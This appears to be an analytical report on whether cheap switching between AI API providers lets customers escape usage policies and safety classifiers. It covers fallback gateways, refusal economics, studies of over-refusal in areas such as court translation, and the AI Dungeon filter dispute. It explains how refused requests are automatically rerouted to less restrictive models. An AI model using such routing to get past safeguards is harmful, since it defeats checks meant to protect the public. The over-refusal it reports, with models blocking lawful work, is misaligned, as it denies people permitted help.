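# Whether Cheap Switching Lets API Customers Escape AI Providers' Usage Policies and Safety Restrictions

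## Providers' rules and what it costs a customer to leave them

An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to a provider's AI model and receive answers. The customer may be a bank, a game studio or a single programmer, and usually pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell API access to their models alongside their public chat applications, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon resell the models.

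AI providers forbid some uses by contract, train their models to decline some requests, block others with separate software, and close the accounts of customers who break the terms. How much these rules achieve depends partly on what a customer loses by switching providers. The rules change what customers do when switching is hard, but if a competitor will do the same work right away at the same price, they mostly determine which company gets the business.

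API customers can choose among several large providers, and none has kept its customers locked in for long. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had held half at the end of 2023. A shift that large can come from new customers choosing other providers as well as from existing customers leaving. Ramzanali and Rajan attribute it partly to the rise of AI coding tools, which has more to do with quality than with providers' rules.

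### Four layers of restriction

The outermost layer of a provider's rules is the contract. Its usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and covers things that no software could detect from a single request, such as who the customer is or what happens to the answers. The contract can't prevent violations by itself, but it gives the provider grounds to act later. Some of its terms don't concern safety. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* mentions that the company's commercial terms also restrict the use of its Claude models to develop competing ones.

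Developers also train models to decline certain requests by rewarding them when they do. The model then replies to such requests in ordinary prose that it cannot help. These trained refusals are stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters and run them without the developer's supervision, so a customer who runs the model on their own machines gets the refusals too.

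A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them, regardless of what the main model would have done. Anthropic sorts the blocks on its recent models into five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building rival AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other areas of the usage policy. It warns developers that harmless security, life-science and machine-learning work can also trigger the classifiers. Such over-refusals, in which a request is refused even though the provider's own policy allows it, give law-abiding customers a reason to consider other providers.

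Finally, providers can enforce their rules against whole accounts. Microsoft filters individual requests to its Azure OpenAI service and also monitors for patterns of use that suggest a breach of its terms. A provider that finds a breach can suspend the customer, which blocks all of its requests, including harmless ones. The best-documented case of a provider cutting off a customer had nothing to do with safety. In 2025, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to Claude models, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the firm. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The purchase fell through. By November, Windsurf was offering its users more than 20 models from at least six developers, and its default was again a model based on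 Claude.

A customer who changes provider leaves behind all four of the old provider's layers. The contract ends, the new model has had different training, the old classifier no longer screens the requests, and a closed account stops mattering. But the new provider has its own layers, so the customer gains only the difference between the two sets of rules. That difference is largest for someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, where no outside company operates a classifier or can close an account. The model still has whatever trained refusals its developer left in it, although a customer who holds the parameters can alter them. A licence may also apply. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta attached licence agreements to its Llama models.

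Changing resellers does much less to free a customer from a provider's rules than changing models does. When a customer uses Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, through Amazon's cloud, Amazon bills the customer, but it is still Anthropic's classifier that blocks requests. The sample refusal that AWS shows developers cites Anthropic's usage policy.

None of these moves changes a customer's legal obligations. Fraud, breaking into computers and producing sexual images of children are crimes regardless of the model used. A hospital owes its patients confidentiality whichever supplier it uses, and the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, for organisations that use AI systems as well as those that sell them. Where a provider's rule repeats the law, leaving removes the provider's enforcement and perhaps a source of evidence, but not the customer's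 liability. Leaving can free a customer from a restriction entirely only where the provider's rule is stricter than the law, as with rules against lawful adult fiction, much security research, and military work that a government is entitled to commission.

### Two claims about exit

Some people think providers' rules are easy to avoid because the products have become so similar. Software calls different models in much the same way, several companies sell models of similar ability, and many more models are free to download. They conclude that a provider that refuses lawful work prevents nothing and loses the work, the revenue and eventually some influence over the industry to a less careful competitor, with more conscientious providers losing more.

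Their opponents argue that a business wants correct answers, a service that stays up, a supplier that its lawyers and security staff have already approved, and no embarrassment. If the strict provider is better at the ordinary work, the customer will tolerate an occasional refusal and stay. Some buyers even regard the restrictions as part of the product, because a bank, for example, is the first to be harmed by a bad answer on its website.

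In a similar dispute over competition policy, Ramzanali and Rajan argue that model providers have become gatekeepers with a "kill switch" over the businesses built on them. They reject the view of some experts that a temporary leader cannot exploit its customers because a better model is always about to appear. They propose a law against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, with exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. They worry about commercial favouritism, not safety rules, but both disputes depend on how easily customers can switch, since a kill switch is a serious threat only to a customer who cannot easily replace the provider's model.

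Switching costs, which are everything a customer gives up or pays to move work from one provider to another, make a provider hard to replace. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolates one that doesn't appear on an invoice, the loss of experience with a particular model. A company that builds a product on a model learns over time where that model is strong, how it fails and how to word instructions for it. Much of this knowledge is useless with a different model. In the paper's two-period mathematical model, an incumbent developer sets a licence fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A business adapts the incumbent's model and gains experience with it. A rival then arrives, and the business chooses whether to switch.

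The incumbent's best strategy depends on how quickly the customer's experience builds up. If it builds slowly, keeping the customer costs too much, so the incumbent charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it builds faster, the incumbent keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that the rival's model stays harder to adopt. If it builds faster still, the incumbent cuts the fee early on, because heavy early use builds the experience that makes it harder for the customer to leave later. When Xu and colleagues assume the customer can carry its experience over to the rival's model, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the customer.

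This theory is about price and openness, and it doesn't measure how large the lock-in is. But it suggests that a refusal affects a customer rather like a surcharge, so a provider can impose one without losing the account until the burden exceeds the benefit of staying. A company with a better model, or with customers who have invested more in learning it, can therefore impose stricter rules. The theory also assumes that customers choose between two suppliers, while most API customers have a further option.

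### Leaving altogether, or sending only the refused requests elsewhere

A customer can move all its work to a new provider, or keep the work where it is and send a second provider only the requests that the first one refused. Economists call using two or more providers at once multi-homing, and engineers call passing a blocked or failed request to another model a fallback. The two ways of leaving have very different costs.

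Suppose a company sends 1,000,000 requests to a strict provider, which refuses 1% of them, or 10,000. An answer to each refused request would have been worth $0.50 to the company. Adding a second provider costs $3,000 in engineering and paperwork. The second provider's model answers everything the first refuses, but it is slightly worse at ordinary work, so its answers there are worth an average of $0.02 less per request. Assume, generously, that moving all requests to the second provider would also cost only $3,000.

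| Choice | Value of answers recovered | Quality lost on the other 990,000 requests | Cost of arranging it | Result compared with staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send only refused requests to the second provider | $5,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $2,000 gain |
| Move everything to the second provider | $5,000 | $19,800 | $3,000 | $17,800 loss |

Adding a provider is therefore worthwhile, but moving everything is not. For N requests, with a refused share r, a value v for each recovered answer, an arrangement cost F and a quality loss q on each ordinary request, partial switching is worthwhile when N × r × v is greater than F. Complete switching is worthwhile only when N × r × v is greater than F + N × (1 − r) × q. On the figures above, the strict provider could refuse up to 0.6% of requests before a fallback became worthwhile, and about 4.4% before moving everything became better than staying. Even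 at 4.4%, the fallback would be better than moving everything, unless the second model were no worse at ordinary work or dealing with two suppliers cost more than the lost quality.

Both camps could cite this company as evidence. It keeps 99% of its requests with its provider, which would see hardly any damage from its rules if it looked only at revenue. But the company also gets an answer from another model to every request the rules were meant to stop. Displacement, the share of refused or banned use that continues on another model, is therefore 100% despite the high retention rate.

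The conclusion depends on the example's assumptions. If the second model gave useful answers to fewer than 60% of the refused requests, the fallback would not recover its cost. Nor would it for a company with fewer than 600,000 requests, because the $3,000 is the same at any volume. The calculation also counts all refusals equally, whether the blocked request was a nurse's question about dosage or something dangerous. The effect of refusing a dangerous request depends on whether any available second model can do the job well. If none can, the strongest model's refusal still has some effect.

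A customer whose account has been closed can no longer keep its ordinary work with the strict provider. It must choose between a second model and none, so the obvious course is to move everything. Enforcement is therefore the only layer that makes customers leave completely, while the other three mostly give them a reason to add a second supplier.

### How a refusal reaches the customer's software

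The $3,000 in the example represents several kinds of work, and the technical part has become small. Software that automatically redirects refused requests must detect refusals, which providers signal inconsistently. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. When a classifier intervenes, the response includes a `stop_reason` field with the value `refusal`. When a request fails a validation check, such as one for copyright, the customer's software receives a 400 error. When the model itself declines, the reply is text in the same form as any other answer.

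When the classifier signals a refusal, Anthropic also returns the category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and a one-sentence explanation. The response has status code 200, the web's code for success, so a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice that the model is refusing its customers' requests. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately and to retry on another model, since the same model will usually refuse again. Anthropic's own retry service, illustrated by the case of Fable 5, uses only Claude models that Anthropic permits.

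Anthropic also charges for some refusals. When its classifiers block a request before any output, it bills the customer if the block is in the biology, rival-model or reasoning-extraction category, where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't bill for these blocks in the cyber and general categories. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is small compared with a $0.50 answer, but it adds up for someone who sends thousands of requests to find out which ones get through.

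Many developers put a gateway between their application and the providers so that they can use more than one company's models. One gateway, LiteLLM, can pass requests in a common format to many providers. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate fallback lists for requests that are too long, for content-policy violations and for all other errors. In one line of a settings file, the developer names a first model and one or more substitutes. When a provider returns a content-policy error, LiteLLM translates it into a standard form and sends the request to the next model on the list.

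LiteLLM's worked example redirects requests from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic. Neither provider is lax, but each blocks some things that the other allows, so a developer whose harmless requests keep triggering one company's filter may want to try another provider. The same setting would also let a developer send requests to a provider with hardly any rules, and the mechanism doesn't distinguish between these uses.

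OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many companies' models through one account, does the same thing from its own servers. Customers rank the models they want to use. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists moderation flags, rate limits and downtime among the errors that trigger a switch to the next model. OpenRouter charges the price of the model that produces the response. Its sample code puts a Claude model first and MythoMax, an open-weight model derived from Meta's Llama 2, second.

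A signal like Anthropic's is hard for such services to handle because the refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error. OpenRouter reports the refusal as a successful response too, in the format of whichever of its APIs the customer's software is using, but it first tries another model if the customer's settings allow it and the application has not yet received any of the answer. Switching later would combine parts of two models' answers, which would be of little use.

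When a model refuses because of its training, the refusal looks to a program like any other text response. Automatic fallback therefore works more smoothly for classifier blocks and content filters than for trained refusals. How often a customer's refused work moves elsewhere depends partly on which layer produced the refusal.

Some difficulties of switching providers remain even with a gateway. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and providers encrypt that reasoning, so another company's model cannot read what the first one worked out earlier in a conversation. LiteLLM drops what the new model cannot decrypt, keeping a readable summary where one exists, and the new model starts its reasoning afresh. This hardly matters for a single question, but it may matter a good deal for a long programming task, where each step draws on hours of earlier work. Large firms also still require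 legal and security reviews of a new supplier.

Customers who use LiteLLM can measure how often their requests move from one model to another, since its logs record which model they requested and which one responded. The strict provider can't measure this because it sees only a refused request with no follow-up, which could mean that the customer gave up, rephrased the question or got the answer elsewhere a second later.

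### The same model under different rules

OpenRouter distinguishes between changing host and changing model. Several companies may host the same model, and if one is down, OpenRouter automatically switches to another. After a moderation refusal, it switches to a different model instead, and only if the customer has chosen one, because it says a different host "can't fix" the problem. This treats the rules as a property of the model, which is a good first approximation, but there is evidence that it is incomplete.

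*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered through the API and through each provider's public website. The researchers wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics. These ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help in killing a head of state. In one week of October 2025, they sent each one to both models by both routes, with the same introductory sentence, and collected 400 answers. Two of the researchers then judged together which answer in each pair showed more moderation. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs, and a small classifier labelled each answer individually.

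The judges agreed on the direction and on little else:

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

These figures are shares of pairs in which one answer was more restricted than its partner, not refusal rates, although the paper's summary reads as if the 18% were one. The human judges saw no difference in moderation for at least 90 of the 100 statements on either model, and a margin of six pairs to four could easily be chance. Claude Haiku's verdicts on ChatGPT matched the humans' only 14% of the time. The separate classifier labelled more of ChatGPT's web answers than its API answers as moderated (86% against 26%), as expected, but fewer of Gemini's (78% against 89%).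 Lipphardt and colleagues also had no harmless statements for comparison and could not tell whether a difference came from policy or from how each company sets up its website to answer. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's web answers were shorter than its API answers.

The study is fair evidence that the access route can change the answer, but weak evidence of how often it does. If the direction of its finding is right, API customers already work under somewhat lighter rules than the public, even before they consider leaving a provider. The researchers also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but Google's system blocked every attempt to have it assess moderation, citing safety. They went ahead with judges from two other companies, a small example of other providers allowing a legitimate task that one had refused.

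Differences between channels are easier to see at cloud resellers, because they publish their settings. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure with a filter for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The filter grades content in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and blocks medium and above by default. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can set the filter to block only high-severity content, make it stricter, or choose a setting for an individual request. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or have it label content without blocking it. In December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for that approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Customers must follow Microsoft's code of conduct whichever setting they use.

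An approved Azure customer can thus remove the classifier layer and keep using OpenAI's models, but the contract, the trained refusals and the account monitoring still apply. The layers are easy to confuse from outside. In April 2026 a customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that the service was declining requests about medical appointments and job listings, although the filters for violence and self-harm were at their least restrictive setting (Mujtaba, 2026, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*). The wording of the refusals suggests that they came from the model, not the filter. If so, switching models might have helped, but changing the filter settings would not have.

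Conditions other than filters also vary by channel. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's or Google's cloud had to agree explicitly to share their prompts with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. A company with strict confidentiality duties might find that harder to accept than any refusal.

Providers also apply different rules to different models and customers, so a customer can sometimes get looser restrictions without switching providers. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers who met frequent refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 try the older Sonnet 4, which had "different usage restrictions". Under trusted access, a provider goes further and lifts some safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes one such programme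 for defensive security work and another for life-science research. A security firm that qualifies gets the refused 1% from the model it already uses, without a second contract or any loss of quality. However, it may have to wait for access to the newest model. Anthropic offered members of the security programme lighter restrictions on Claude Opus 5, but had not yet opened the programme to Opus 5.5.

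## What people choose when one model refuses and another answers

Much of the evidence on how people react to refusals comes from Arena, a free website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. When one model refuses and the other answers, the vote shows which response the visitor preferred.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, distinguishing ethical from technical refusals. Ethical refusals cite law, morality or safety, as when a model refuses to explain how to hack a computer. Technical refusals cite a limit of the model, such as having no access to today's gold price. Pasch counted responses that gave both reasons as ethical refusals, and labelled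 those that included a warning but still attempted the task as disclaimers, not refusals. A small language model trained on these labels then sorted all the responses. It correctly classified about 88% of the labelled examples held back for testing.

| Response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
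| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Visitors disliked ethical refusals, in which a model says it won't help, more than technical refusals, in which it says it can't. After adjusting for which models were competing and how long their responses were, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Both models in a pair receive the same prompt, so the gap does not arise merely because refused prompts are unusual. In many of the ties, both models probably refused.

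Visitors penalized refusals less when the request was plainly objectionable. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. Ethical refusals won 11% and lost 43% of the time on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% and lost 34%. But they won only 5% on sexual or violent prompts, so visitors were not always more forgiving when a prompt was flagged. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but the figure suggests that over-refusal causes a good part of the resentment.

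### From votes to market shares

A vote shows which of two responses one person preferred. To estimate how market shares would change if a provider altered its rules, economists use a discrete choice model. It gives each option a score for the features that researchers can observe, such as accuracy or length, and adds a random amount for everything they can't. Each person picks the option with the highest total. Under a standard assumption about the random part, the chance of choosing option A over option B follows the logit formula:

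chance of choosing A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the two observable scores, and exp(a) means 2.718 raised to the power a. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Researchers find the scores that best fit the votes.

Suppose a proprietary model's answers score 2, an open-weight model's answers score 1, and a refusal from either scores −1. One prompt in ten is risky, and the proprietary model refuses all the risky prompts while the open-weight model answers them. The proprietary model's share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, on safe prompts and 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or 12%, on risky ones. The table shows how its share changes if both models follow the same rule.

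| Rule for risky prompts | Proprietary share of safe prompts | Proprietary share of risky prompts | Proprietary share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proprietary model refuses | 73% | 12% | 67% |
| Both refuse | 73% | 50% | 71% |
| Both answer | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The better model gains under either common rule, because the weaker one loses its only advantage. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found a similar pattern when they used Arena votes to estimate a discrete choice model of whether users send risky prompts and which language model they choose, given that it might refuse. Proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares, but they also refused more often than open-weight models. This strictness let weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts and made the market less concentrated. If all models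 had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

*Safety vs. Performance* (2024) makes a related theoretical argument. In its account, an established company gives up some performance for safety because it risks its reputation if its model behaves unsafely. A newcomer faces less scrutiny, so it can meet a lower safety standard and enter the market more easily. Both works imply that a minimum restriction binding every provider could reduce competition somewhat, even if it prevented harm.

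The strict provider loses little overall, as in the case of the company that redirected only its refused requests. Its share of all prompts is six points lower than if both models answered everything, while the open-weight model gets 88% of the votes on the prompts the rule was meant to stop.

That 88% holds only if everyone picks one of the two responses, but Arena visitors can also reject both as bad. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) studied 128,317 comparisons from 2024 and 2025, and visitors rejected both responses in 15% of them. The formula allows for this with a third term in the denominator. If rejecting both scores 0 in the example, the open-weight model gets 67% of the votes on risky prompts, and 24% of visitors reject both responses. A refusal therefore moves less work to the other model when that model's answer is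 poor enough that some people would rather use neither.

Refusals are only one reason to use several models. Fradkin and colleagues allowed tastes to differ between people and found that accuracy mattered most on average, but that some users valued it much more than others. When they estimated which of ten models' answers to the same prompt each user would like best, no model came first in more than 29% of cases. They also estimated that giving each user the best of the ten answers would beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample, 65% of the time. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, also used Arena votes and found that people's tastes differ mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting.

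A customer who already uses several models for such reasons has done most of the work of setting up a fallback, so it may be worth sending refused requests to another model even if refusals are rare. However, matching answers to tastes doesn't always require a second supplier. When Fradkin and colleagues described a user's tastes in Gemini's instructions, the new answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time on a smaller set of prompts. Instructions about style would not get a request past a safety classifier, though.

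### What refused users do next

People may prefer another model's answer without leaving the model that refused. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used public logs of conversations with 15 models to measure whether people sent another message after a refusal. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model replies, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the randomness in models' responses, comparing many near-identical prompts that were sometimes refused and sometimes answered, to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the prompt. For example, one request for a synopsis of an invented cartoon episode involving hypnosis appears ten times in the log of a GPT-4 model, which refused it nine times and answered it once.

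Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. For one open-weight model, Koala-13b, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after. The effect also varied with the users. Refusals by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

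Some people try again after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages written after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. The logs don't record whether those who stopped took the request to another model or abandoned it. An answer may also invite more follow-up questions than a refusal does. Kireyev's figures therefore measure lost conversation rather than how many people switched models or closed their accounts.

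### The manner of refusing

Two providers with identical usage policies can annoy their customers to different degrees. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this with 480 American participants, who rated 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Each participant read a query and a motive for asking it. The same request for classic jokes, for example, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone looking for material to use against a group of people. The participant then saw a prepared response, which was a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, or "partial compliance". Partial compliance gives general information on the topic but leaves out anything specific enough to act on, and never mentions refusing.

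Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. They rated bare refusals lowest on satisfaction, helpfulness and willingness to use the model again. Partial compliance lowered these ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The assigned motive alone made almost no difference, while how well the response matched participants' expectations mattered most. Because participants were acting out motives and judging single responses, the study is better evidence about first impressions than about whether users would stay with a model.

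Other data also suggest that the wording of a refusal matters. In Pasch's comparisons, ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or engaged with the content of the prompt. Kireyev found that short refusals by one version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced continued conversation by 16.6 points, and long ones by 9.6. A provider can therefore lose less goodwill by changing how it words a refusal, while still withholding the same information.

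For API customers, however, partial compliance has a drawback that the ratings don't capture. A person may find a vague answer gentler than a refusal, but software is no better at detecting a vague answer than at detecting a trained refusal, so the company may discover the missing details much later. A plain refusal with a reason, or an answer that states what it leaves out, may serve a business better.

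Newer models refuse differently from those in most of these studies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful prompts. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals and no reason in 23%. Most of the refusals without a reason came from older models, and GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. In 39% of refusals, the models supplied a safer alternative straight away. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in no more than 4% by early 2026. Li and colleagues did not study how users reacted to these refusals. The safer alternatives may have reduced the penalty that Pasch measured, and the ethical reasons may have increased it.

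### From free users to paying customers

Arena visitors pay nothing, sign no contract and bear no liability for what a model writes. They switch by clicking on the other answer, and they judge one response at a time, so their votes are weak evidence about reliability over months of use. A company has more to lose by switching, so the votes almost certainly overstate how readily it would close an account. But a company with a gateway can use another model's answer almost as easily as an Arena visitor can. For such a company, the votes are better evidence of where it will send refused requests than of whether it will leave the provider.

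The person who receives the refusal is often a user of the API customer's product rather than the customer itself. Kireyev points out that companion apps and role-play sites reach models through a provider's API and lose engagement when those models refuse. These companies can't easily measure the loss by trying another provider, because the new model will also differ in capability, style, speed and price.

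Refusals matter little to a business whose work rarely triggers them. *HealMed* (2026) covers four proprietary models answering open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These rates are below the 0.6% at which a fallback began to pay for itself in the earlier example of a company with 1,000,000 requests. GPT-4o exceeded that threshold in Zulu, where it refused 2% of questions.

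Criminal courts have much more reason to look for another model. The models tested in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries for reasons of content or ethics. Translating a witness statement about a violent crime is lawful and necessary, and courts can't avoid disturbing evidence. Both rates are above the 4.4% threshold in the earlier example, where moving all the work became better than staying.

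Customers who want a less restrictive model can usually find one. *PowerBench* (2026) compares 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another, along with a control group of requests. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. Models that refused more of one type of request tended to refuse more of every type, including the controls, so a customer who finds a less restrictive model for one purpose will probably find it less restrictive for others too.

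Records of API use better reflect how paying customers behave. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the share of firms using several models on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure had grown, but most firms still concentrated their use on one. They interpret this as experimentation, not lasting reliance on several models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models, but OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), they are developers who want that option, and large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent. Enterprises that have validated a model in their own systems probably migrate more slowly. These usage patterns don't show how many customers added or dropped a model because of refusals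 rather than price or quality.

After a refusal, an API customer may also switch to another model from the same provider, as Anthropic's retry service allows. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, another Claude model can usually serve a request that a Claude 5 model's classifiers decline. But the service works only through Anthropic's API, so customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have to arrange the retry some other way.

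## AI Dungeon and the move of fiction and role-play to laxer models

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah start-up Latitude, lost players over content rules in 2021 and later changed model suppliers. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on an early OpenAI model that anyone could download. In July 2020 it gave paying players a version called Dragon, which used a model based on GPT-3 and accessed through OpenAI's API. AI Dungeon's announcement described the underlying model as one of the most powerful in the world. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

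### The filter of April 2021

By early 2021 some players were generating stories about the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI and Latitude disagree about who raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found the stories and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players, that it noticed the stories itself and approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to ban them.

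Latitude agreed with the ban but objected to having to either build its own filter in very little time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence of the kind common in adventure games. Latitude thought there was a real risk that OpenAI would shut it down.

Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content* reports that Latitude began testing its own filter on April 26 without telling players. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that a character who was a mother could no longer hug her children goodbye. Latitude's software also wrongly banned some players, in some cases for text the model had written. Latitude later removed unsafe material from the data it had used to adapt the model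 to the game, and said that OpenAI's base model also contained such material.

Players were at least as angry about privacy. Latitude's staff read flagged private stories, and if a story seemed to break the rules, they might read the player's other stories. Around the same time, a player revealed a security flaw that had made every story accessible. In a sample of 188,000 adventures from four days in April, the player found that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. The filter therefore alarmed many more players than those writing the kind of story it targeted, and many of them were writing about adults.

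In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. Under the agreement, requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. OpenAI continued to handle all other requests. Players waited longer for responses from Latitude's models, but they could write anything that Latitude's less strict policy allowed.

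### The players' exit

Some players had already found another service. On March 21, 2021, a month before the filter, the volunteer research group EleutherAI had released two open-weight GPT-Neo models, the larger with 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *Year One* describes them as proofs of concept that had sat in storage for months. EleutherAI then released GPT-J, with six billion parameters. NovelAI, a new storytelling service, adapted GPT-J to fiction and released it as Sigurd on June 16, according to NovelAI's *Models*.

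CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted NovelAI, says the service launched in late April, around the time Latitude introduced its filter. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the open beta, which required a subscription, to June 16. CoreWeave reported that NovelAI gained 40,000 registered users in three months and had more than 10,000 active subscribers. According to OpenAI's website, AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day at the time of the dispute, so NovelAI was a substantial rival.

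CoreWeave was advertising its own services, and its figures don't show how many of these users came from AI Dungeon. But NovelAI let people load their old story files at launch, so it evidently expected some to arrive with unfinished adventures. This also reduced an unusual obstacle to switching, which was some players' attachment to their characters. One player described restarting an adventure with what felt like the same character.

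Players who moved gave up a much larger model. The biggest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as GPT-J. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to quality, and NovelAI's additional training on novels and short stories probably made up some of the difference. In return, players got encrypted stories and more freedom over what they wrote. We can't tell from their departure how many would have left over refusals alone, because they were also escaping staff who read their work.

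Customers who want a permissive model for fiction now lose less quality by switching, because they no longer have to accept one as small as GPT-J. NovelAI trained its own models in 2023, adapted Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, and in autumn 2025 added GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. Its newer Xialong model is a version of GLM-4.6 trained further on stories.

### Latitude's own change of supplier

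Latitude also moved its main business away from OpenAI. It approached the Israeli company AI21 Labs soon after AI21 released its Jurassic-1 models, according to AI21's *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022). AI21 says Latitude switched because of OpenAI's restrictions on violence and the cost of running the game. As the new supplier, AI21 had reason to present OpenAI as inflexible, but Latitude's own apology also mentions the restriction on fantasy violence.

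Latitude may have lost little quality at first, because AI21's largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. After some experiments, Latitude moved to the 17-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 Grande, which was faster and cheaper and seemed good enough for the game. It used some of the savings on a feature that generated several responses and picked the best one. Any quality lost in moving from Jumbo to Grande therefore resulted from cutting costs rather than from seeking looser rules.

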